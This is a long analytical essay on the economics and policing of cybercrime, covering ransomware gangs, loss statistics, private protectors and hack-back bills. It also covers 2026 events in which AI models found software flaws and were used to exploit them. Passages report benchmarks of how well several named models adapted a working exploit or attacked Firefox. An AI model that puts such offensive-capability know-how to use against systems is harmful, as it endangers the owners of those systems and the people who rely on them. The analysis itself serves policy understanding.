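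A ransomware attack on a large company can bring in millions of dollars, but it takes more kinds of work than most individuals can do well. Someone has to break in, find the important systems, write software that encrypts files reversibly, negotiate with the victim and launder the payment. This effort makes sense only against valuable targets. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argued that an attacker who works on victims one at a time must choose those with more to lose than average.

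Criminals have divided up the work. Some specialise in breaking into networks and sell the access. Developers supply the ransomware and a payment site to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. The developers of LockBit, for years one of the most active brands, took 20 per cent. This spreads the cost of writing the software over hundreds of attacks. Leaked messages from 2022 revealed that Conti, another gang, paid salaries and had managers and a recruitment department.

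A gang also needs a reputation. A company will pay only if it expects to get its files back. An established gang can point to earlier victims who recovered their data, and it loses future income if it cheats, whereas an anonymous beginner can offer little assurance. This incentive sometimes fails. In 2024, the American company Change Healthcare paid $22 million to the gang ALPHV. The affiliate behind the attack complained that ALPHV had kept the whole sum, and the gang then closed down.

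AI can do some of these jobs, but it does not give a newcomer a reputation or a trustworthy money launderer. It will probably make ransomware gangs smaller before it lets many people carry out ransomware attacks alone, though someone working alone could still make many small demands that victims pay without much thought.

### What does cybercrime cost?

Anderson, Barton and colleagues wrote *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) at the request of the British Ministry of Defence, which wanted a careful estimate after critics suggested that earlier studies had exaggerated the problem. The paper distinguishes three kinds of crime: old crimes that have moved online, such as tax fraud; crimes whose methods the internet has changed, such as payment fraud; and new crimes that depend on computers. It also separates direct losses, indirect losses and the cost of defence.

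According to Clayton (2020), a co-author of the study, tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars per person, and fraud that had moved online, such as banking fraud, cost tens of dollars. The new computer crimes cost about ten cents per person, while people spent about $100 each on defence.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) repeated the earlier study and found that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, was now online. The pattern had otherwise changed little, even though smartphones had replaced many personal computers. Payment fraud had doubled, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, but card sales had grown even faster.

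In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI that they had lost $20.9 billion to cybercrime, or about $60 per inhabitant. That was 26 per cent more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI received over a million complaints that year, compared with 288,000 in 2015, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. Fraud made up 85 per cent of the losses, so most of the money went to people who deceived their victims rather than exploited software flaws.

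The FBI also counted AI-related scams separately for the first time. It recorded 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). Those losses are about 4 per cent of the total. The true share could be much higher, because victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI.

These totals include only what victims report, and the ransomware figure is especially doubtful. The FBI counted $32.3 million in losses from more than 3,600 complaints, or about $9,000 each, but Change Healthcare had paid two-thirds of that total in a single ransom the year before. Security Point Break (2026) reports the FBI's explanation that many victims leave out lost business and repair costs.

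Surveys can err in the other direction and overstate losses. In another chapter of the same volume, Florêncio and Herley show that if one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, scaling the results up to 200 million adults adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Nobody can report a negative loss, so no opposite error cancels it out. In a 2006 American survey on identity theft, including two answers that the researchers had rejected would have roughly tripled the total. Industry estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime also vary widely. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* cites one firm's figure of about $1 trillion for 2019 and another's forecast of $6 trillion a year by 2021.

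Part of the reason the internet has not collapsed is that its users spend far more on protection than many criminals earn. Herley cites an estimate that a botnet responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. Hundreds of millions of people had to filter out its messages.

The 2019 study concludes that it would make economic sense to spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on responding to crime, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Governments are particularly bad at prosecuting the people who run the servers and botnets that other criminals use, even though catching one operator can hinder many of those criminals.

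## Who keeps order on the internet, and who goes unprotected?

Companies and associations do most of the daily work of keeping order online. They block far more attacks than the police investigate, and many of the people they protect have never heard of them.

### Blocklists and large mail providers

Anyone can send an email to any address, so every mail server has to decide what to accept. Many servers consult shared blocklists, such as those of the non-profit Spamhaus. Spamhaus gathers evidence partly through spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses. If a machine sends mail to a trap, Spamhaus can add that machine's internet address to its list, and servers that consult the list will then refuse the machine's messages.

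Once Spamhaus lists an address caught sending spam in one country, mail servers everywhere that use the list can block it within minutes. To get the address removed, the machine's owner has to stop the spam and ask Spamhaus to delist it. No court takes part, and no law requires anyone to use the list, but so many servers do that a listed sender loses much of its audience.

Large mail providers can also impose rules on senders. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to prove where the mail comes from. The sender publishes a cryptographic key alongside its domain name and signs each message with a matching secret key. Gmail uses the published key to check the signature, which someone forging the sender's address can't produce without the secret key. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated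 messages in 2024. Few businesses are willing to lose every customer with a Gmail address, so they comply.

### Networks that absorb floods

Cloudflare began as a content-delivery network, a company that keeps copies of websites on machines around the world so that pages load quickly. The same machines can absorb a DDoS attack.

Suppose the candle shop signs up. Its web address now leads visitors to Cloudflare instead of the shop's own server, whose location stays hidden. Cloudflare's data centres all announce the same internet addresses, so each visitor, and each hijacked machine in a botnet, reaches a nearby data centre. This divides the flood of requests among the centres, each of which discards requests that look automated and passes the rest to the shop.

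In 2025 Cloudflare reported an attack of about 30 terabits per second, which is 30,000 times what a one-gigabit office connection can carry. If that traffic were spread evenly over 300 cities, each would receive about 100 gigabits per second. Real botnets are not spread so evenly, but a large network has spare capacity.

Private protectors also defend one another. In 2013, attackers tried to knock Spamhaus offline with one of the largest floods of traffic then known, and Cloudflare absorbed much of it.

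### Browser makers and cloud companies

An encrypted website shows the browser a certificate, which confirms that the site controls its domain name. The browser accepts it only if the organisation that signed it is on a list of trusted authorities, and the browser's maker controls the list. In 2017 Google decided that the security company Symantec had issued certificates improperly and announced that its browser, Chrome, would gradually stop trusting them. Symantec sold its certificate business within months. In 2018 Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure", which gave small shops a reason to encrypt too.

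Cloud companies can protect people by changing a default setting. In 2021 Google switched on two-step verification for more than 150 million people, so that signing in required a second proof of identity after the password. Google said that thefts of their accounts fell by half. Hardly any government could change the habits of so many people in a few months.

### Why protection concentrates

Shared protection is cheaper because attacks rarely hit everyone at once. Suppose that 10,000 shops are each under attack 0.1 per cent of the time, or about nine hours a year, and that the attacks are independent. To protect themselves separately, they would need 10,000 sets of equipment. On average only ten shops are under attack at any moment, and the number almost never exceeds 25, so a shared provider could manage with 25 sets. (It would need more if a single botnet attacked thousands of shops together.)

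A large provider also learns about new attacks sooner. If it protects a fraction *s* of all websites, and an attacker tries a new method on *k* sites chosen at random, the chance that the provider sees at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If an attacker tries a method on ten websites chosen at random, a provider that protects a fifth of all websites has an 89 per cent chance of seeing it, while one that protects a thousandth has a 1 per cent chance. A provider that recognises the method can block it for all its customers. Better detection attracts more customers, whose traffic improves detection further.

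This advantage depends on attackers repeating themselves. AI agents that write a new exploit or message for every victim could weaken it, because one attack would reveal less about the next.

Concentration is also dangerous because a fault at one company can disrupt many others. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file in Cloudflare's systems, with no attacker involved, made many websites, including X and ChatGPT, fail for about three hours.

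### Who decides which sites get protection?

Cloudflare stopped protecting the Daily Stormer, an American neo-Nazi website, in August 2017. It had defended the site from attacks while insisting that it did not judge its customers' opinions. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, changed his mind after the site's operators claimed that the company secretly shared their ideology. He told staff that he "woke up this morning in a bad mood" and decided to remove the site, according to Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*.

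On the same day, Prince explained in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* why he thought his own decision was dangerous. Cloudflare then handled about 10 per cent of internet requests. Attacks had grown so large that a site that upset anyone could hardly stay online without a giant network protecting it. The first demands that Cloudflare drop the Daily Stormer had come from hackers who wanted to attack the site. Withdrawing protection therefore let criminals decide what people could read. Prince argued that courts and legislators should make such decisions, under rules that people can know in advance.

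The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, objected that security services often have few competitors, according to Fortune (2017). Others thought Cloudflare had been too willing to protect hate sites. ProPublica reported that Cloudflare gave these sites the personal details of people who had complained about them.

In 2022 Clara Sorrenti, a transgender streamer, led a campaign for Cloudflare to drop Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users stalked and harassed people. The Associated Press (2022) reported that Cloudflare at first refused, but blocked the forum on 3 September. In *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, denied giving in to the campaign. He wrote that threats on the forum had created an immediate danger to human life, and that the police were acting too slowly. He also complained that infrastructure companies had no emergency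 procedure for working with legal authorities.

Kiwi Farms turned to DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, which dropped it two days later. But *No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of the disruption, found that the forum got back online by sending its traffic through other internet providers and stayed stable after a second recovery in October.

A protector such as Cloudflare can expose a customer to attack within minutes, and without a hearing, by withdrawing its service. A small shop that had done nothing wrong would have little recourse. But a determined group can often find another way to stay online, as the Daily Stormer did.

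### What do governments add?

Governments can do things that a private protector cannot lawfully do alone, such as arresting people and seizing their property. These actions often reduce crime only briefly.

In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 web addresses belonging to "booters", sites that let anyone rent a DDoS attack. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied five months of traffic, using data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. Attack traffic fell only temporarily, and one booter quickly reopened at a new address.

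Other measures had similar results. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) describes advertisements that warned people in Britain who searched for DDoS services that using them was illegal. The advertisements seemed to work, but the effect vanished soon after they stopped. When the largest hacking forum banned advertisements for these services, the sellers moved to private channels on Discord and Telegram.

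Police sometimes depend on private protection companies for evidence. Some booters use the same companies as other websites, and *Assessing the Aftermath* notes that one investigation began with the operator's Cloudflare account, which was linked to his Google account, and led to an arrest in 2018.

The police operation against the ransomware gang LockBit probably did more lasting damage. In February 2024, British, American and other police took over its servers and website. The gang opened a new site within a week, but the police had obtained information about its affiliates and publicly mocked its leaders, damaging the reputation its business relied on. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments to all gangs fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Other causes included the collapse of ALPHV and more victims refusing to pay.

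Dmitry Khoroshev, whom American prosecutors named as LockBit's leader, is a Russian citizen. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and its police have usually left ransomware gangs alone if they attack only foreigners. A foreign government can freeze a suspect's assets, seize servers outside Russia and arrest him if he travels abroad, but it cannot stop him from starting again. A safe haven protects criminals only while its government finds them tolerable or useful. Russia arrested members of the gang REvil in January 2022 at America's request, but cooperation largely ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

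Governments can also help potential victims directly. On 30 November 2026 the FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign that offers advice on AI-driven attacks through all 55 of its field offices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. Large companies, local businesses, police departments and county governments can take part. The bureau had seen attackers go from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. Advice alone cannot give small organisations the overnight monitoring that many of them lack.

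### Who is left exposed?

Security specialists sometimes speak of a "security poverty line", below which an organisation cannot protect itself adequately. A small firm may lack money, but it may also have no one who understands the warnings it receives, or rely on software that its supplier no longer fixes.

Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found ransomware in 88 per cent of breaches at small and medium-sized organisations, compared with 39 per cent at large ones. These are shares of known breaches, so they do not show that a small firm is more likely to suffer a breach. But a small firm is less able to survive weeks without its records.

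Hospitals find it hard to shut down machines for repairs, and patients can die when systems fail. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the American insurance scheme for older people, between 2016 and 2021. Size alone does not guarantee good security. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, whose parent company is one of the largest in America, exposed the data of about 190 million people.

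American local governments lost some of their shared protection in September 2025, when the federal government stopped funding a centre that had given them free warnings and monitoring. The centre now charges for membership. In Mexico and Taipei, AI-assisted attackers took data from similar public bodies.

Volunteers maintain much of the free software that large companies use. In a 2024 survey by the software company Tidelift, 60 per cent of maintainers said they were unpaid. An attacker exploited this by spending more than two years winning the trust of the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems, and then hiding a back door in the program. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in March 2024, before it had spread widely, because logins were taking half a second too long. The burden on volunteers became far heavier in October 2026.

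Poorer countries have fewer cybersecurity specialists and less money to hire them. In a World Economic Forum survey published in 2025, 15 per cent of respondents in Europe and North America lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The figure was 36 per cent in Africa and 42 per cent in Latin America. These are opinions, but Costa Rica's experience supports them. Its president declared a national emergency in 2022 after the gang Conti disabled government systems, including those for collecting taxes.

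Cheaper attacks would hurt such organisations most, since many have escaped so far only because attacking them did not pay.

### Should victims be allowed to strike back?

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in the United States, even if its owner attacked first. Some American politicians want to license private hackers by reviving letters of marque, which governments once issued to let private ships, called privateers, capture enemy vessels. KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats* reports that President Madison issued more than 500 in the War of 1812 and that the United States has issued none since. Many privateers turned to piracy, especially in peacetime. An 1856 treaty banned privateering, but the United States did not sign it.

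Representative David Schweikert introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* in August 2025. Uren (2025), in *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, liked the idea of private hacking in some circumstances but thought the bill would not pass as written. Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced another bill on 15 July 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Mike Lee's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), it would let the president license private hackers to disrupt foreign attackers and seize their assets. License holders would have to post a bond, log everything they did and avoid knowingly targeting American citizens, and they would be protected from lawsuits over authorised acts. Schweikert's bill went to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs and Lee's to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. Both will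 lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

President Trump has meanwhile created a more tightly controlled programme without waiting for Congress. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (12 August 2026) allows approved companies to spy on foreign criminal groups and damage their systems on the government's behalf. Officials from the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing, and may not approve any that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. Hacking back outside the programme remains a federal crime (Mondaq, *White House Authorizes Private Sector To Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*).

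The memorandum called for detailed procedures within 60 days. Four days after that deadline, the administration was still preparing to appoint the programme's leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*.

A separate proposal in the Senate's annual defence bill would have contractors break into foreign systems under the direction of US Cyber Command, but only the military could use that access to cause damage. Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) reports that supporters want to offset China's advantage in numbers, which some experts put at ten to one. The bill's future became uncertain after the November elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

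The best argument for private counterattack is that it could reach criminals whom foreign police will not arrest. In the earlier example, the risk of punishment was 1 per cent for each attack. Even if private hackers punished everyone investigators identified, it would rise only to 5 per cent. Punishment would then have to cost an attacker 19 times what he hoped to gain to deter him, and seizing the proceeds of one theft costs him far less than that. Private hackers might still return money to victims or destroy servers that would be expensive to replace.

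Identifying the attacker is also the step most prone to error. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* reports that Nick Carr of Microsoft, who ran a cybercrime investigation team, warned that few organisations can identify attackers reliably. Criminals often work through other people's machines, so a counterattack against a botnet could damage thousands of home routers whose owners did nothing wrong. The article also quotes researcher Lukasz Olejnik's concern that attacks might hit systems linked to a foreign state and lead to conflict between governments. The memorandum increases this risk because it treats a group as independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

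Companies have reasons to hesitate too. Gary Brown, once Cyber Command's senior lawyer, told Breaking Defense that contractors who run operations from their own equipment could become legitimate military targets. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* says many companies also worry about legal liability.

Supervised operations against well-identified gangs could do some good. Letters of marque are riskier, because privateers who keep part of what they seize have reason to choose rich targets over dangerous ones. If Russia, China and others issued similar licences, countries would treat one another's privateers as criminals, and the internet would move closer to a free-for-all.

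### A decentralised order with a few large protectors

If no government can police the whole internet, most people will probably buy protection from a few large providers, or receive it free, while others remain exposed. This is an inference from how protection works today. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people without a state would join associations that protected them by physical force, and that one association would come to dominate each territory. Online, shared capacity and data concentrate protection in a few providers without any fighting between them.

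End-to-end encryption is a counterexample, because it gives a student in Lagos the same encryption as a government minister. When two people use WhatsApp or Signal, only their own devices hold the keys to their messages, so neither has to trust the company with the contents. The student still depends on the company for the app and its updates, and encryption cannot protect the messages if someone breaks into the phone.

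Some security software is free. The non-profit Let's Encrypt, for example, issues certificates at no charge to hundreds of millions of websites, many of which would not have paid for one. But large companies provide much of its funding, and the certificates work only because browser makers accept them.

These examples support a narrower conclusion, that protection can reach nearly everyone if it can be copied at almost no cost, even if a few companies distribute it. Protection that needs spare network capacity, constant attention or quick repairs tends to be concentrated in a few providers, and people who cannot afford it depend on someone's generosity. For instance, Cloudflare gives basic protection against floods of traffic to anyone who signs up, but it will not restore a hospital's records. AI could make some of the scarce work cheap to copy. If an agent could safely install the candle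 shop's patches overnight, the shop would rely less on a large provider for repairs but would still need one to survive a flood of traffic.

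## What happened in 2026 when software flaws became cheap to find?

In 2026, AI models began to find serious flaws in widely used software much faster than people could repair them. Attackers had similar models, so the year is an early test of whether easy access to attack skills leads to a free-for-all. By the end of November, some security firms had so much work that they were turning victims away, but the internet and the businesses that depend on it were still running.

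### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services, so that they could fix their products before attackers had a comparable tool. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

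The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, warned that month that new patches, exploits and autonomous attacks would probably overwhelm security teams, and that attackers would gain more than defenders. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several warnings about what would happen if attackers got such a model. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos". Some sceptics thought calling the model dangerous was a way of advertising it.

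The model found many flaws. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that about 50 organisations had found more than 10,000 by June, when Anthropic invited roughly 150 more to join. Repairs were much slower. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger of findings listed 37,966 possible flaws and marked only 217 as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

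Most of these findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. Anthropic said in October that it had manually checked only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates at the time and lacked the people to check the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public by November. Of these, 217 had been fixed, maintainers had received another 4,866 but not yet fixed them, 1,654 were duplicates, Anthropic had withdrawn 419, and 193 were waiting to be sent.

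The figure of 217 is almost certainly too low, although Garrity calls the numbers damning. He himself found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, which usually lists a flaw once a fix is available. He also thinks duplicates arise because somebody else finds and fixes a flaw while Anthropic's report waits. If so, many of the 1,654 are already harmless. In October, Microsoft issued its largest software update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws. Researchers had apparently found many of them with Claude, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*.

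The quality of the reports is a more serious problem. Anthropic now lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which leaves the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic, his project rejected 19, confirmed 6 as minor flaws and was still assessing 9.

Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws, but this is weak evidence for Garrity's further claim that the flaws cannot be very dangerous. That rate is no lower than usual for published flaws, and people report flaws privately so that they can be fixed before attackers learn of them.

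### Black October

Five serious problems became public between 16 and 23 October, and people in the industry began calling the month "Black October". Hacktron, which sells AI-based security testing, lists the five as flaws in the programming language PHP, Google's decompression program Brotli, the home media server Plex and the code-storage service GitLab, and weak secret keys at eMudhra, which issued website certificates.

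The two PHP flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm. They could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. About 70 per cent of websites whose server language outsiders can identify use PHP. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* traces the problem to a version from 2012.

At least two teams independently used AI to find the flaws. Ryan Austin of the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, available to him as an approved defender under the Daybreak programme, according to Hacktron's *php2shell*. The other team worked at Wiz, a security company that Google owns. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that people had suggested such an attack as early as 2004 but could never make one work. Wiz says one researcher did in a week what would once have taken a specialised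 team several months, according to Head Topics' *AI Accelerates PHP2Shell Exploit Discovery and Defense* (2026). This is the company's own estimate, but AI plausibly explains why two teams succeeded within months of each other after so many years.

The maintainers planned to publish the fix on 22 October, but information about the flaws began to spread two days earlier. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reconstructs the events from the PHP Foundation's account and Fastly's own traffic data. On the afternoon of 20 October (all times UTC), the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate on social media, without technical details. At 19:30 the maintainers announced that they would bring the release forward to 14:00 the next day. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. It deleted the video, but copies spread. Advice that the maintainers had sent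 to a few infrastructure providers may have leaked later that evening.

Fastly, which carries traffic for many websites, first saw a scanning tool named after the flaws at 03:59 on 21 October, ten hours before the fix. By 14:00 it had seen such tools used from more than 100 internet addresses.

Someone tried to use the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak. The attempt was recorded by one of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers. According to Clubic's *PHP2Shell*, it apparently could not have succeeded. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Since at least two honest teams had found them with AI, a criminal or a government may have done the same.

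The US National Security Agency told website owners to install the fix at once or go offline until they could. Several European and Australian government bodies took their sites down as a precaution. The fix covered only recent versions of PHP, so volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý prepared fixes for older ones.

### Millions of attempts, few confirmed break-ins

Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to use the PHP flaws in the ten hours before the fix. It counted tens of thousands within an hour of publication, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by 22 October.

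These figures include activity by people who meant no harm. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and about a third carried labels such as "authorized exposure check". Attackers can fake these labels, but many companies do test their own servers, and researchers count vulnerable machines.

Confirmed successes were far fewer. On 24 October Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI search company Perplexity, saw attackers run commands 35 times on three of his decoy servers. He had set up the servers to make the attack easier, so this proved that the method worked but gave little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

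The security firm Dream found the first real victims. A group that Dream suspects of links to China looked at 19,000 Palo Alto Networks firewalls (devices that filter network traffic) and picked out 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. It broke into 24, according to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*. It used one to reach an internal server at a US government-affiliated organisation and steal login credentials. Unit 42, Palo Alto's research group, checked the attackers' tools and confirmed the results. The attackers had AI tools installed, including Claude Code, but Dream has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

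Dream's success rate of one in ten was probably close to the best that attackers could manage. PHP2Shell depends on how a server arranges its memory, which varies with the PHP version, the PHP settings and the website, so an attacker must adapt the exploit to each kind of target. Firewalls of the same model are nearly identical, so one adaptation could work for all 240. Ordinary websites vary much more, so attacks on them would probably succeed less often.

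Some early reports of successful attacks were doubtful. Unit 42 reported that attackers had used the flaws to enter a European government's network, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how they got in. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said attackers were using the Brotli flaw, but when the security firm ELLIO replayed one attacker's method in its laboratory, the method failed in all 50 attempts.

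The true number of victims is surely higher than the confirmed number. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, says in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually become public weeks or months later, after investigators have finished. Still, criminals who control thousands of websites tend to get noticed, because they use them to send spam, spread malware or demand ransoms. Hacktron found no convincing evidence of this in the first days after disclosure, and at the end of the month Wiz still had not seen a complete successful attack in its own data.

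### How fast did people install the fixes?

Owners updated about 4.3 million PHP services a day on 22 and 23 October, and then the pace dropped sharply. About a week after disclosure, Censys, which scans the internet, found 11.2 million services running a repaired version and 32.5 million running a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Another 60 million did not reveal their version. The count of vulnerable services is somewhat too high, because some suppliers repair the flaw without changing the version number.

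Wiz found faster progress. The number of exposed vulnerable machines in its data fell by about 67 per cent in the first week, though nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. Wiz's data mostly covers companies that pay for security, while Censys's covers everyone, which would explain much of the difference.

Many owners did not know they had anything to fix. A firewall's control page may run on PHP, for example, but few people think of a firewall as a PHP server. On 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the PHP flaws, and suppliers were still investigating 354 of them. Owners of Plex servers had less excuse, because Plex had published its fix in early August. On 17 October, a day after a researcher described the flaws, attackers began installing cryptocurrency miners on Plex servers that still lacked the fix.

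Experts made mistakes too. The volunteers behind the free operating system Alpine Linux run their own copy of GitLab, which had a severe flaw that its maker fixed on 12 October. The volunteers installed the wrong version, and attackers targeted them on 20 and 21 October. On 22 October, the volunteers installed another version, but the flaw remained because their system used a standard component instead of GitLab's repaired one. They found no sign that the attackers had got in, but rebuilt the server and replaced every password.

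Large companies moved faster to protect their users. Chrome blocked eMudhra's weak keys within two hours of the report. Amazon updated the affected software for many of its cloud customers by the end of October. Shops that ran their own servers had to repair PHP themselves, but a shop whose hosting company did it may have been safe before its owner heard of the problem.

Attackers also moved quickly. In one case that Google studied, an AI agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

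### What could open-weight models do?

Epoch AI tested whether Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap in the Firefox browser. It gave the model a particular version of Firefox and the code changes developers had published since. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from any visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Part of each attack relied on an unpublished flaw, so the model did more than study other people's repairs. But the six successes are less impressive than six separate ones would be, because they all used the same flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

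Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. It also chose the task and prepared the environment, so a criminal with the same model would have more to do. As Lambert points out, an attacker must still get people to visit the page. Epoch AI recommends that developers deliver new versions sooner after changing public code, and avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

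Hacktron gave five models a working PHP2Shell exploit and asked each to adapt it to a new target, an isolated copy of MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia.

| Model | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded in 6 hours 10 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Succeeded on a local copy, but failed on the remote target after more than 20 hours |
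| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Never completed the first step |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Never completed the first step |

This result comes from a single target, and a skilled person working with an open model might have done better. Hacktron also sells a service built on AI models. But the result fits what happened in October, when many attackers had the exploit and few could make it work. Hacktron's *open weight models vs frontier models* compared how many flaws eight models could find in one program, and the gap between open and frontier models was narrow. Open models may therefore lag further behind in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

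GLM-5.3 probably did better on Firefox because every copy of a given version is much the same. An attacker can test an exploit on their own copy until it works, then use it on everyone running that version. Adapting PHP2Shell to each new kind of target takes a frontier model several hours, which is expensive relative to what an attacker could gain from a small shop. If an open model could do this for a few dollars, millions of badly maintained websites would become worth attacking.

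Hacktron also attributes the lack of mass attacks to how hard it is to make money from stolen data. It thinks attackers have recently gone after companies that handle cryptocurrency or access to AI models because these are easier to sell.

### Are attackers using more flaws?

Google counts zero-days that attackers have used. It recorded 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* (2026). The monthly average rose from about 8 in 2025 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026, with 22 in August alone.

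August accounts for much of the increase. Without it, the average for 2026 would be between nine and ten zero-days a month, not far above the rate in the record year of 2023. Such a jump can occur when one group uses several zero-days in a campaign or a large supplier publishes many fixes at once, and Google warns that both affect its monthly figures, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Defenders may also have got better at noticing zero-days, perhaps by using AI. Google revises its counts when it learns of older incidents.

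Google counted 127 flaws of all kinds that attackers used in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from about 10.5 a month to almost 18. If these totals include the zero-days, the number of exploited flaws that already had a fix rose from about 2.5 a month to between 6 and 7. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to turn published fixes into exploits, as with exploit_agent. The monthly number of newly published flaws doubled over the same eight months, to 10,740 in August, but attackers used only one in 431 of those published in 2026.

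Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam sees two possible reasons why zero-days rose so little. AI may not yet be good at finding important unknown flaws, or governments and dealers may be finding many and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely. PHP2Shell is evidence against the first explanation, at least for frontier models used by skilled people. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once.

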